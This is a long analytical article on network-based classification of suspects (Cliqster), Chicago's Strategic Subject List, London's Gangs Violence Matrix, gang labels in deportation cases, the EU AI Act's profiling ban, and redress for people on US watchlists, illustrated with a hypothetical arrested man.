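A separate network is a group of people who are all connected, directly or through others, and who have no links to anyone outside the group. The last column shows density, the share of all possible pairs of people that are linked.

Shokat Fadaee and colleagues were more careful than some others in the field, because they kept convicts in a separate category. *Early Identification of Violent Criminal Gang Members* (2015), by contrast, uses a network of people whom police had arrested together and calls all of them offenders. But the "suspicious" category in Shokat Fadaee's study includes both Osei, whom police arrested once and released, and an arms dealer under UN sanctions. The researchers don't report how many of the 316,990 had been arrested and how many were under sanctions, so the study can't show whether people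 like Osei differ from convicts. The difference they found could come entirely from the sanctioned people.

Another odd feature of the data is that all but a few of the separate networks contained people from only one category. Police often arrest several people together and courts convict only some of them, so networks that mix convicts with unconvicted people ought to be common. Osei and the driver would form such a network if a court convicted the driver. The compilers may have given everyone in a case the same label, or recorded links mainly between people who already shared one. In either case, the shape of a network would partly reflect how the compilers kept the records.

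### How Cliqster describes a network

Cliqster starts by finding cliques, which are groups in which every person has a link to every other. It uses only cliques that nobody else could join, so if Osei, the driver and the second passenger all have links to one another, they count as one clique of three and not also as three pairs.

The software then gives each clique a weight. For any two people, it adds up the weights of all the cliques that contain both of them. It chooses the weights so that this total comes as close as possible to 1 for pairs who have a link and to 0 for pairs who don't. "As close as possible" means that it minimises the sum of the squared errors:

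J = Σ (total for the pair − Y)²

Here *Y* is 1 if the pair has a link and 0 otherwise. Minimising *J* produces one equation for each clique:

Aμ = d

The unknown weights are in μ. Each entry in *A* is the number of links that two cliques share, and a clique's entry with itself is the number of links it contains. Each entry in *d* is the total number of links in a clique, because all of them appear in the network.

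The researchers illustrate this with a network of ten people. Persons 5, 6 and 7 form a triangle, and so do persons 4, 5 and 7. Each triangle has three links, and they share the link between 5 and 7. If the weights are *x* and *y*, the equations are:

3x + y = 3

x + 3y = 3

The solution gives each triangle a weight of 0.75. The four unshared links then total 0.75 each and the shared link totals 1.5, so the squared errors add up to 0.5. If both weights were 1, the unshared links would be right, but the shared link would total 2 and the squared error would be 1.

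The model began with the probability that two people have a link, which can't exceed 1. The researchers dropped that limit to make the calculation faster, so a total of 1.5 is possible. The network's other five cliques share no links with any other clique, so each gets a weight of 1.

Cliqster describes a network by this list of weights, sorted from largest to smallest. The list contains no names, offences or dates. Cliqster also treats all links alike, so a brother counts the same as an accomplice. The Brazilian Federal Police network in *Deep Learning Criminal Networks* (2023), by contrast, separates criminal ties from family and friendship ties for 8,894 of its members.

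One of the researchers' aims was a short description. Theirs used about 50 numbers for a sample of 1,000 people, compared with about 800 for singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarising a table of data. Graphlet decomposition, a rival method, used about 20.

### Sorting crowds and sorting people

Before building Cliqster, the researchers tried to sort people into the five categories using simple measures. They trained a statistical model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The model was right 40.61% of the time when it used each person's number of links, and 46.89% of the time when it used PageRank, which gives people a higher score for having links to well-connected people.

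These results are hard to judge because the researchers don't give the make-up of the test set. The "suspicious" category holds about 60% of the people, so if the test set kept the same proportions, labelling everybody "suspicious" would have been right about 60% of the time, more often than either measure was. If the test set had equal numbers from each category, guessing at random would have been right 20% of the time, and both measures would have done about twice as well as that.

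The researchers took the poor results as a reason to look for a better technique, but they tested Cliqster on a different and easier task. They drew 1,000 people at random from one category, kept the links among them and calculated the weights, and did this 1,000 times for each category. To classify a new sample into one of two categories, instead of five, the software found the three labelled samples with the most similar weights and chose the label that most of them had. With 40 labelled samples, it told samples of suspicious individuals from samples of convicted ones 97% of the time. It needed 100 labelled samples to tell lawyers from politicians 74% of the time.

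Telling two groups apart is much easier than telling which group one person belongs to. Suppose adults in one city are on average a centimetre taller than adults in another, and heights in both have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. Someone who knew the two averages could measure 1,000 people from one of the cities and name the city correctly about 99% of the time. If they measured only one person, they would be right about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

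The same may be true of networks. To use the 97% result on Osei, the police would need 999 other people from his category, and to choose them they would already have to know his category. The only test on individuals, the earlier one, was wrong more than half the time.

### Would counting the links do as well?

Even for large groups, it isn't clear that cliques distinguished suspicious individuals from convicts, because the number of links alone might have been enough. A sample of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, so a sample of suspicious individuals, at 18 links per million pairs, would have about 9 links, while a sample of convicts would have about 21. If the number of links varied only by chance, a rule that called any sample with fewer than 15 links "suspicious" would be right about 95% of the time.

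The table applies the same reasoning to all four of the comparisons that the researchers reported.

| Comparison | Expected links per sample | Accuracy from counting links, in theory | Cliqster's reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious and convicted | 9 and 21 | 95% | 97% |
| Suspected terrorists and convicted | 103 and 21 | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Suspected terrorists and politicians | 103 and 77 | 92% | 99% |
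| Lawyers and politicians | 311 and 77 | Nearly 100% | 74% |

The theoretical figures are probably too high, because a few people with very many contacts would make real samples vary more. Shokat Fadaee and colleagues' chart for convicts runs to about 40 weights, more cliques than 21 links could form, so some samples must have had far more links than the average.

Counting links could explain most of the first two results and a good deal of the third. It fails badly to explain the result for lawyers and politicians, who should have been one of the easiest pairs to tell apart that way. Cliqster's description must therefore hide some of the difference in link numbers, possibly because the researchers used only each sample's 20 largest weights, as they did in another test. Samples of lawyers and of politicians would both have many more than 20 cliques, so their lists of 20 weights would look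 much the same, while a sample of suspicious individuals would have only about nine cliques. If this guess is right, the 97% came largely from counting.

The results for lawyers and politicians also seem inconsistent. The accuracy chart for this test has a scale starting near 20%, while the other three start at 50%, the rate for guessing between two categories. With few labelled samples, the software may have done worse than guessing. Yet when it used the 20 largest weights to group samples from all five categories without any labels, the researchers report a mean error of only 0.015 for lawyers and 0.011 for politicians. If that means 1% or 2% of samples were put in the wrong group, it is hard to see why labelled examples made the task so much harder. The researchers don't define the error, which may measure distance instead of mistakes.

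They could have settled the main question by giving the same classifier only the number of links, or by comparing samples with equal numbers of links, but they report neither test.

### What the number of links measures

If the number of links explains the result, the result is weak evidence of how suspects and convicts behave. Based on the published densities, convicts in the data average about 7.1 links each, about a quarter more than the 5.7 for suspicious individuals. But the samples of convicts would have more than twice as many links as the samples of suspicious individuals.

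The rest of the gap comes from the categories' different sizes. A random sample of 1,000 includes one in 165 of the convicts but only one in 317 of the suspicious individuals, so a convict's contacts are nearly twice as likely to be in the sample too. If the compilers had found another 150,000 convicts with just as many links each, a sample of convicts would have about 11 links, close to the 9 for suspicious individuals, without any change in the convicts' behaviour.

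Even the remaining difference may reflect record-keeping. A trial produces documents that name co-defendants, companies and relatives, and a compiler can turn each of these into a link. A suspect released the next morning may appear only in a single line on a police website. Convicts would then seem better connected because more people had written about them. Rostami and Mondani's two networks for one Stockholm gang differed widely because they came from different police records.

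The thousands of samples don't remove this problem, because they all come from the same five sets of records. A classifier can learn to recognise those sets without learning anything about suspects or convicts in general. The lawyers are an extreme case, because the data contain only 3,723 of them, so any two samples of 1,000 would have about 270 people in common. The researchers say they kept the members of the training and test sets apart. This guards against testing the software on examples it has already seen, but it doesn't show that the pattern would appear in another compiler's records. To show that, they would need to train Cliqster on one company's data and test it on another's.

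### The public file and the patent application

The researchers published their data in a file on Shokat Fadaee's university web page. This is useful because it lets other people check the results, and World-Check's records are available only to subscribers. But the file was a copy from about 2013. If a court acquitted someone in 2016, World-Check might have deleted its record, but copies of the file already downloaded would still list that person as suspicious. The researchers don't say whether they removed the names. Even without names, an unusual pattern of links can sometimes identify a person.

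The university also saw a commercial use for the method and applied for a patent in January 2014. Four of the study's five researchers were among the inventors. Northeastern University's *Analytic Frameworks for Persons of Interest* (2014) reasonably argues that banks need better tools because their existing software flags many harmless transactions and misses suspicious ones.

The application goes much further than the experiments. It claims a system that would take one "potential person of interest", find a clique that fits that person and infer their category from it. In its example, the software labels a selected person as a possible "convicted individual" because of their clique. If the driver and the second passenger both had convictions, the software might put Osei in the same category, though no prosecutor ever charged him. The application's accuracy tests are the ones on samples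 of 1,000, so they don't show how often the system would put a single person in the wrong category.

Another version in the application uses only a person's number of links, which it compares with the typical range for each category. A similar measure in the study was right 40.61% of the time. The averages for "suspicious" and "convicted" people were 5.7 and 7.1 links, so someone with six would fit either category.

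Northeastern University also describes a way to infer "hidden links". If two people share a large enough proportion of their contacts, the software adds a link between them, even if nobody has observed one. This could help detectives find accomplices who avoid being seen together. It could also link Osei to another electrician at his firm whom he has never met, because they have the same workmates.

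The patent application covers a companion tool that searches the news for names. In *Automatic Tool for Scouring the Internet and Generating Names*, Northeastern University offered to license the tool to banks' compliance departments, governments and regulators. It said the tool finds people "who have participated in such activities", meaning illegal or suspicious ones, and helps update a client's blacklists. But the tool works from websites and news feeds, which often report only an accusation. A sample screen in the application shows a named 26-year-old under the heading "Terror", with a confidence level of 50%.

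### Later work

The researchers ended their article by saying they wanted to see "how we can get law-enforcement agencies to adopt our methods". They thought Cliqster could help detect "subversive sets of individuals with the potential to act in concert". No police force or bank appears to have said publicly that it uses the method.

Others have continued to look for signs of wrongdoing in the structure of networks. *Detecting Suspicious Entities in Offshore Leaks Networks* describes an algorithm that scores the suspiciousness of people and companies in leaked records such as the Panama Papers, which revealed the clients of a law firm in Panama. It uses international sanctions blacklists as its standard for who is "bad". The algorithm at least scores each person or company individually, as an investigator would need. But a high score means only that someone's connections resemble those of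 people whom governments have listed, rightly or wrongly.

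## Police lists that rank people by risk

Shokat Fadaee and colleagues could classify samples of 1,000 people much better than they could classify one person. Chicago's police were already scoring individuals by then.

A risk ranking starts with recorded facts about each person, such as arrests for violence or age at the last arrest. The designers give each fact a weight, which ideally reflects how often people with that history were later involved in shootings. Software combines the weighted facts into a score, and the police decide what to do about the people with the highest scores.

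Police forces usually defend these lists as a way to help people as well as catch them. Many of the people most likely to shoot somebody are also likely to be shot, and an officer who knows their names can offer them help before either happens. Police in Chicago and London both made this argument.

### Chicago's first list

Chicago's Strategic Subject List grew out of research by Andrew Papachristos, who also worked on the study of how shootings spread through networks. He had observed that people who commit crimes with violent associates run a higher risk themselves. Engineers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built a model based on this observation. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list for RAND, a research organisation.

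The first model used only shared arrests to count a person's links, direct or through one other person, to people who later became homicide victims. It covered five years and gave recent links more weight. The estimated risk rose faster than the number of links, so two links added more than twice as much risk as one. For people with many links, the formula put the odds of being killed at thousands of times those of the general public. That was probably an artefact of the formula's curve, and the engineers capped the figure at "500+".

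Suppose Chicago police had arrested Martin Osei along with the driver of a car he was in. If someone shot and killed the driver a year later, Osei would be one link away from a homicide victim in the network, and his risk score would rise although he had done nothing new.

Analysts at police headquarters reviewed the results and changed some of the names. They meant to give each district its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. The list of 26 March 2013 had 426 names. The department considered them "persons of interest", although the model estimated their chance of being murdered, not of committing murder.

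### What the list changed

The best test would have been to choose at random which high-risk people to list, but the department was unwilling. Saunders and colleagues instead compared the 426 people on the list with 17,754 others who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests and risk score. The weighted group was equivalent to about 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower, at 209 against 269, so the researchers adjusted for the difference.

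| Outcome within a year | Listed people's likelihood, relative to similar unlisted people | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Being shot | 0.80 | 58% |
| Being murdered | 1.04 | 96% |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 33% |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1% |

Only the last result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is based on nine listed people compared with five in the weighted group. The researchers tested five outcomes. If the list had no effect, at least one of five independent tests would still produce a result this strong about 5% of the time.

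The list included three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year after it appeared. Listed people were about twice as likely to be killed as others with links to a victim, but more than 99% of them survived the year. Murders in the city fell by about four a month when the list came in, but the decline had begun earlier. The researchers found similar falls when they tested each of the previous six months as the start date.

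The police explained the extra arrests by saying that detectives looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped them solve crimes. It could also have looked more accurate than it was, because being on it made a person more likely to be arrested. This is a common problem when predictions are checked against later arrests. The study counted arrests, not convictions, so it can't show whether the detectives found the right people.

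District commanders received no specific instructions. Most told officers to make contact with listed people at home or when they noticed them in the street. Listed people became about 50% more likely to have a police stop on record, but this did not account for the shooting arrests. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers watched at the department's performance meetings. The guidance that senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. One of the 22 districts sent a representative of a non-profit organisation with the police to warn people of their risk.

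The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) replied that RAND's findings were out of date, because the department was now using version 5 of the model, which it described as more than three times as accurate. It added that RAND had studied how the list was used, not how well it predicted. Both points were fair. The engineers reported that 29% of a later version's top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which is far better than chance, but about 284 of the 400 were not.

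### A score for everyone arrested

Version 5 gave a score of up to 500 to everyone whom Chicago police had arrested and fingerprinted in the previous four years. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, a public data file without names, gives its eight inputs:

- age at the latest arrest
- times shot
- times a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violence
- arrests for illegal use of weapons
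- drug arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

The department told the public that the new model relied on a person's own record instead of their associates. But Miles Wernick, the engineering professor who designed it, told South Side Weekly that the software then adjusted each person's score towards the scores of people arrested with them, much as the score-spreading formula does.

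The newspaper found that a teenager with four drug arrests had the maximum score of 500, which only 153 people shared, although he had never been shot or arrested for violence or gun offenses. Wernick looked him up and said that a relatively high number of people arrested with him had been involved in shootings. The public file left this out, so neither the teenager nor anyone studying the file could have worked out the reason for his score.

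Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, analysed the file for Upturn, a research group. Of the 398,684 people in it, 287,404 (72%) scored above 250, the level at which a police spokesman said people came "on our radar". A threshold that includes so many people does little to help officers decide where to start. Age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. A 29-year-old like Osei would have scored higher than a 50-year-old with the same record, mainly because of age.

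Posadas also counted 133,474 people as never arrested. Posadas probably misread the file, since the city's inspector general later found that only people who had been arrested could get a score. The file counts only certain kinds of arrest, so somebody arrested only for shoplifting might have appeared to have no arrests.

Nobody has published the number of scored people without a conviction, and the model did not use case outcomes. Chicago magazine cited a finding that about 6% of felony cases filed in the county between 2005 and 2009 ended without a conviction. That figure leaves out people whom police released or prosecutors declined to charge, so the share of arrests that ended without a conviction was probably much larger. According to the Policing in Chicago Research Group at the University of Illinois at Chicago, 20.9% of alleged gang members had no arrest for violence, weapons or drugs.

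The magazine also calculated that 56% of the city's Black men aged 20 to 29 had a score. Having a score showed only that the police had arrested someone in the past four years, but the magazine took it to mean that the police considered all these men at risk of violence. The model didn't use race, and Wernick said that his tests found no racial bias in the scores. Even so, the model could rank only people whom the police had already arrested.

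### Help and threats

The department said the scores guided "custom notifications", in which police, community members and social service workers visited people at high risk. The visitors offered job training, help with school qualifications and treatment for addiction. In 2016, according to Chicago magazine, the teams attempted 1,024 visits and completed 558. Only 26 people attended a meeting where officials and social workers offered support. The department never published how many people accepted a job or a treatment place, and the ACLU's Illinois branch said it had requested such figures without success.

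The visitors also warned that, under the department's order on the programme, police would seek "the highest possible charges" if the person they visited was arrested later. An offer of training to Osei would therefore have come with a threat he would not have faced without the visit.

Chicago magazine compared the small number of people attending meetings with 280 scored people whom police arrested in four gang raids that year. The comparison is weaker evidence of enforcement than it seems, because anyone arrested in the previous four years had a score. The department's own orders are better evidence, because they let commanders use the score as one of ten criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders.

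The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviewed the last two versions of the models. By July 2018, the models had scored 399,412 people. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone who stayed out of trouble during that time kept the old score.

Officers also misunderstood the list. The department's data identified 16.3% of scored people as gang members, but one commander estimated 95% and an intelligence officer said all of them were. The county sheriff had access to the scores, the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors, and officers had been writing them into arrest reports since 2015, but senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

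The inspectors' most important criticism was that several inputs treated an arrested person as guilty, even without a conviction. Osei's drug arrest would therefore have counted towards his score even though no prosecutor charged him. The inspectors wanted future models to distinguish arrests that led to convictions from those that did not, and to take account of whether anyone brought a charge. They accepted that waiting for a verdict could make a score too late to be useful, and they took no position on whether an arrest alone predicts involvement in a shooting.

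A model meant to protect people from being shot left out shooting victims whom police had never arrested, but it could score someone arrested for speeding. The department said this was because its records had a unique number for each arrested person but not for each victim.

The programme ended on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants. Hollywood (2024), a co-author of the RAND study, concluded in *Person-Based Predictive Policing* that the models mostly predicted victims and that the police never settled on what to do for them. The reasons why somebody might be shot vary widely, and an officer can't tell from a single number which one applies. He found few other police forces using such systems, although Pasco County in Florida had scored people by their arrests and by how often police had suspected them of crimes, and had sent them letters.

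### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. The force could add anyone it had identified as a gang member, even without an arrest, if reliable intelligence from more than one source supported this. A source could be the police, another agency or people in the community. The force defined a gang as a fairly durable, mainly street-based group of young people who see themselves as a group and engage in crime and violence.

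Each listed person, whom officers called a "gang nominal", received a harm score based on violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence about access to weapons and involvement in gang violence. The score put the person in a red, amber or green band, with red for the greatest harm.

*Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (Mayor of London, 2018) covered more than 7,000 people who had been on the list. At any time, 38% of those listed had a score of zero, meaning that the police had no recent charge or intelligence connecting them with violence. They were labelled "gang nominals", just as gunmen were, and the average person stayed on the list for more than two years, although the police could argue that the young people with a score of zero were the most worth reaching because a gang had not yet drawn them in.

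In November 2018 the data protection regulator, the ICO, found that the Metropolitan Police was running its Gangs Matrix unlawfully, although it accepted the list's purpose. The force did not properly distinguish victims from offenders and shared the data more widely than it needed to, according to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*. The failure to distinguish victims mattered because Amnesty International had found that 75% of listed people had themselves been victims of violence, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*. The ICO also found no effective central oversight for several years and no agreements on how other organisations could use the information, according to Local Government Lawyer.

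The force shared information with councils, probation officers, youth offending teams, schools and health services. It said this helped people find mentors, work or a new home away from a gang. But the same information could lead a landlord or an employer to refuse someone. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, said people needed to know a listing would not damage their chances of housing or a job.

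The force stopped circulating lists while it drew up agreements. By early 2021, twelve of London's 32 boroughs had signed an agreement, according to the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021), an update from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime. Officers had also reviewed everyone in the green band and removed 488 people who had no current connection to a gang. For many of those who stayed on the list, officers recorded evidence of gang membership for the first time. The ICO lifted its enforcement notice in February 2020.

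MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) tracks changes to the list over eight years, using a snapshot from each October.

| | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | 3,331 | 3,783 | 2,012 |
| In the green band | 53.5% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| Black African-Caribbean | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| Under 18 | 18.8% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| In custody | 28.5% | 32.2% | 37.0% |

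The reviews cut the number of people on the list by nearly half and removed many children, but left its racial make-up almost unchanged. MOPAC found that young Black men were over-represented even compared with people whom the police had recorded as violent offenders or victims. Serious crime accounted for part of the gap. Black males made up about 74% of the suspects and victims in police records of threats to life, though the numbers were small. In MOPAC's statistical model, offending history was the strongest predictor of being listed, but ethnicity had a smaller, separate effect. Police records of offending partly reflect where officers look, so adjusting for them may hide some of the bias.

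### Whether the Matrix worked

The Metropolitan Police concluded that the Matrix "saves lives", based mainly on data about 7,000 people who had been on it. Their convictions, cautions and warnings rose before the police added them, fell sharply while they were listed and kept falling after they were removed. They also became victims less often.

Offending did fall, but the list may not have caused it. Police tend to list people after a run of offences, and many such runs would end anyway. People also commit fewer crimes as they leave their teens, and about a third of those listed in 2017 were in custody, where they had less opportunity to offend. RAND compared Chicago's listed people with similar unlisted ones, but the force's account of its figures mentions no such comparison.

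Nobody can tell how much help listed people received either. In September 2020, eight years after the Matrix started, the Metropolitan Police began a three-month pilot to record the support it offered them, in only two of its twelve command units. Some listed people surely got mentors or new homes, but the police, who could produce counts of stops and arrests automatically, had nothing comparable for help.

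### Settlement and replacement

The human rights group Liberty took the Metropolitan Police to court over the Gangs Violence Matrix on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK. According to Liberty (2022), the force settled in November 2022 and admitted that operating the Matrix was unlawful because it breached the right to private and family life. It agreed to remove most of the people listed, and to tell anyone who asked whether they were on the Matrix and who had received their data. The force's own statement, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), still called such tools essential to protecting the public.

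The force closed the Matrix on 13 February 2024. It kept the data for a year so that people could ask for their records, and planned to destroy everything after that.

Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, drops the gang label and scores people for particular offences. Katrina Ffrench and Whitfield accept that it is more systematic, that listings are time-limited and that the police don't share the information with other agencies. Those changes answer several of the ICO's objections. But 67% of the people on it in May 2024 were Black, and Ffrench and Whitfield call it racially discriminatory. Ffrench founded UNJUST UK, so she is hardly neutral, but that figure comes from the police.

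### Gang labels in deportation cases

In the United States, a gang label can now lead to deportation without a conviction. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Immigration officers scored people on a form that became public in court. Eight points were enough to validate somebody as a member, and a tattoo or clothing that officers thought showed allegiance to the gang counted for four points each. Under the form's instructions, officers were to consult a supervisor and a government lawyer before validating anyone whose points all came from symbols or associations.

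The government flew more than 130 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Act that month. An immigration official, Robert Cerna, told the court that many of them had no criminal record in the United States because they had not been there long. That is a reasonable point about new arrivals, but he added that the lack of information about each person "actually highlights the risk they pose". By that reasoning, a clean record counts against a person instead of helping to clear them. In April 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that people facing removal under the Act must have notice and a chance to challenge it.

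Local police records can have the same effect. In 2019 police in Maryland recorded Kilmar Abrego Garcia as a member of the gang MS-13, citing his Chicago Bulls hat, his hooded top and an informant. An immigration judge relied on that record when refusing him bail. He had no convictions when the government deported him to El Salvador in March 2025. The government admitted the deportation was an error because another judge had forbidden it, but officials then cited the gang label to defend keeping him out. Prosecutors later charged him with smuggling migrants, and he pleaded not guilty.

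### Predicting homicide in Britain

In April 2025 Statewatch published documents about a British Ministry of Justice project, originally called the "homicide prediction project". The ministry wanted to find out whether police data could improve its estimates of which people on probation would commit serious violence. It said the work was only research.

Statewatch said that the project used data on people who had never been convicted, including victims. It pointed to a data-sharing agreement that covered the age at which a person first appeared in police records as a victim, and markers for self-harm and mental health. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. Both could be partly right, because a convicted person's file may also record times they were a victim, or arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Even if the ministry is right, a model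 might therefore learn from such arrests.

Homicide is also so rare that a large improvement in prediction may have little practical use. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a method that raises the number of future killers from one to six among the 100,000 people it picks. That is a 500% improvement, but the police would have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach the six.

### The European ban

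Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to judge things about a person, such as their behaviour. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and lists nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough on their own for such an assessment.

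Despite the ban, police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly connected with criminal activity. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places, so customs officers may, for example, use known smuggling routes to predict where drugs will turn up. Systems that assess a person's risk of offending but don't rely solely on profiling remain legal as "high-risk" AI, which is subject to duties such as human oversight.

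Chicago's later model would be hard to defend under this rule if police used the score alone to decide who was likely to shoot somebody. The department could reply that the model also predicted victims, whom the ban doesn't cover, and that analysts reviewed the names. The ban might not apply to London's Matrix at all, because software that only adds up points under fixed rules may not count as AI.

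An arrest without a charge is harder to classify. A police force could argue that Osei's arrest is an objective and verifiable fact. But the arrest shows what the officers did that night. The fact directly connected with a crime is the cocaine under the seat, which may have had nothing to do with him. If an old arrest satisfies the exception, a European force could rank released suspects much as Chicago did, as long as an officer looked at each name.

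## How a listed person can challenge the listing

Limits on how officials use a list help Martin Osei only if he can find out he is listed. Redress is a procedure for asking an organisation to review, correct or remove a listing. Osei could complain to the government, go to court, or ask a data company for its record on him.

### The American traveller programme

Suppose officials have recorded Osei as the driver's associate, and the border agency rejects his application for Global Entry, which lets approved travellers through the border faster. He can complain through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). The program deals only with travel problems, so he could not use it if a bank froze his account, as Just Security points out.

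If Osei's details match a watchlist record, his complaint goes to the Threat Screening Center. Its redress office asks the agencies behind the record whether the listing is still justified. Osei doesn't see their evidence, and nobody outside the government takes part in the decision. According to GAO, the department may then write that it has made the necessary changes to his records. It will not tell him whether he was ever on the list.

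People whom screeners mistake for somebody else get more practical help. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) puts them on a Cleared List, and the department may give them a seven-digit number to enter when they book flights. The border agency can also add a note to its system so that officers stop pulling them aside.

Americans on the No Fly List have a fuller procedure. If an airline turns them away and they complain, they can ask the government to confirm the listing and, where possible, give reasons. They can send evidence in reply, and the head of the TSA can then keep them on the list, remove them, move them to a less restrictive list or ask the Threat Screening Center to reconsider. GAO found that only nine people asked for reasons between December 2021 and September 2023. The government moved one of them off the No Fly List, and the other eight cases were still open when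 the period ended. One person appealed to the head of the TSA and stayed on the list.

The redress process has no overall deadline. GAO recommended a deadline in March 2025, along with 23 other changes, and by August the agencies had completed one of the 24. The other official channels are of little use. A member of Congress who asks about a constituent may only be told that the person should apply to DHS TRIP, and agencies answer freedom of information requests by refusing to confirm or deny that any record exists.

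### What the redress figures mean

Three figures about the programme seem hard to reconcile. About 2% of applicants match a watchlist record. In 2022, 370 people complained that they were on the list, and nine of them were on it. The government removed from the list about a third of the listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023.

The last figure comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's January 2025 report, which counted 268 listed complainants. According to GAO, citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, and 289 of them concerned the watchlist.

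| Result of the complaint | Number |
|---|---|
| Stayed on the watchlist with no change | 171 |
| Came off the watchlist | 88 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 |
| Had never been on it, but screeners had confused them with someone who was | 21 |

The first three rows add up to the board's 268, and 88 is about a third of that. The 2%, by contrast, is a share of everyone who complains, most of whom had trouble for reasons other than the watchlist, such as a random search. Someone who applies to DHS TRIP is therefore very unlikely to be on the watchlist, but has a fair chance of being removed if they are.

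Only nine of the 370 people who complained in 2022 because they thought they were on the watchlist were listed, which is puzzling because 268 listed people complained in less than two years. GAO found that those 268 complained about extra searches, questioning at customs or losing Global Entry. Most of them probably didn't say they were on the watchlist. If so, people are poor judges of whether they are listed.

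These results do not show that a third of all listed Americans should come off the list. The board put their total at about 6,000, so fewer than 5% of them complained in this period. The cases against those who did may have been unusually weak, since someone with a real connection to a terrorist group might prefer not to write to the government. A removal also does not prove that the original listing was wrong, because the person may since have cut ties with a suspect.

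The fact that 171 people stayed on the list doesn't prove that their listings were sound, because the agencies that supplied the evidence also reassessed it, and the complainants had no chance to answer it.

### Whether to tell people who are searched repeatedly

The board proposed that the department also tell some Americans whether they are on the Selectee List, whose members get thorough searches at airports. This would apply to people who complained after officers had sent them to extra screening several times. Beth Williams, a Republican member of the board, dissented.

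The argument for disclosure is that these travellers already have good reason to suspect they are listed and can't contest the listing without confirmation. More than a dozen members of Congress, quoted by Just Security, have objected that people must "blindly refute the government's allegations without knowing what they are". The proposal is also narrow, since it would have applied at most to some of the 268 listed people who complained.

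The objection is that even one honest answer can help a terrorist group. If five members of a cell complain and the department tells only two that they are listed, the group knows which three to send. Confirming a listing may also reveal that somebody has informed on the person. And a search at the airport is a much smaller burden than a ban on flying, so the government has less reason to risk telling people they are listed for searches.

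Airports search people at random and for reasons unconnected with terrorism, so a search is an ambiguous signal of listing, although a defender of disclosure might argue that a cell could learn as much by buying tickets and seeing who gets searched as it would from official confirmation. The 2022 complaints support the objectors to disclosure. If 361 of 370 people who believed they were listed were mistaken, a suspect would learn much more from official confirmation than from a few searches. The same figure is also a reason to answer people, because hundreds of them were worrying about a listing that didn't exist.

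The proposal has little chance for now because, according to Nextgov, Williams was the only member left on the board in April 2026. It also would not have helped foreigners, who make up almost all of the watchlist. Travis LeBlanc, a member whom President Trump dismissed, had suggested extending redress to citizens of other countries.

### Three American lawsuits

The fuller procedure for the No Fly List exists because thirteen citizens and permanent residents, some of them military veterans, sued the government. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), they said that airlines had refused to let them board and that the government wouldn't say why. Judge Anna Brown of the federal court in Oregon ruled that the old redress process violated their right to due process. She held that being unable to fly was a serious loss and that a person who could not learn the reasons had almost no means of correcting a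 mistake. She ordered the government to give the plaintiffs notice and a chance to respond.

The government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. In 2015 it introduced the current procedure, which a federal appeal court found adequate in 2019 even though the government may still withhold some of its reasons and evidence and need not hold a hearing with witnesses.

*Elhady v. Kable* was a challenge to the much larger watchlist behind the No Fly List. Twenty-three Muslim US citizens described long detentions at the border and repeated searches. They won in 2019, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that delays and searches at airports and borders did not deprive them of liberty in the constitutional sense, because they could still travel. They also failed the test from *Paul v. Davis*, which requires damage to reputation together with a loss of legal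 status. The court found no public damage to reputation because the government keeps the watchlist secret, and that secrecy had also kept the plaintiffs from answering the allegations against them.

The Supreme Court considered a challenge to a No Fly listing in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents questioned him in Sudan about the mosque he attended in Oregon, told him he could not fly home, and offered to help him get off the list if he became an informant. He refused, and sued in 2013. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that the courts had nothing left to decide. It later declared that it would not list him again "based on the currently available information".

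All nine justices ruled that the case could continue because the declaration did not rule out listing Fikre again if he did the same things, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful, and it sent the lawsuit back to the lower courts. Two justices added that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case has ended.

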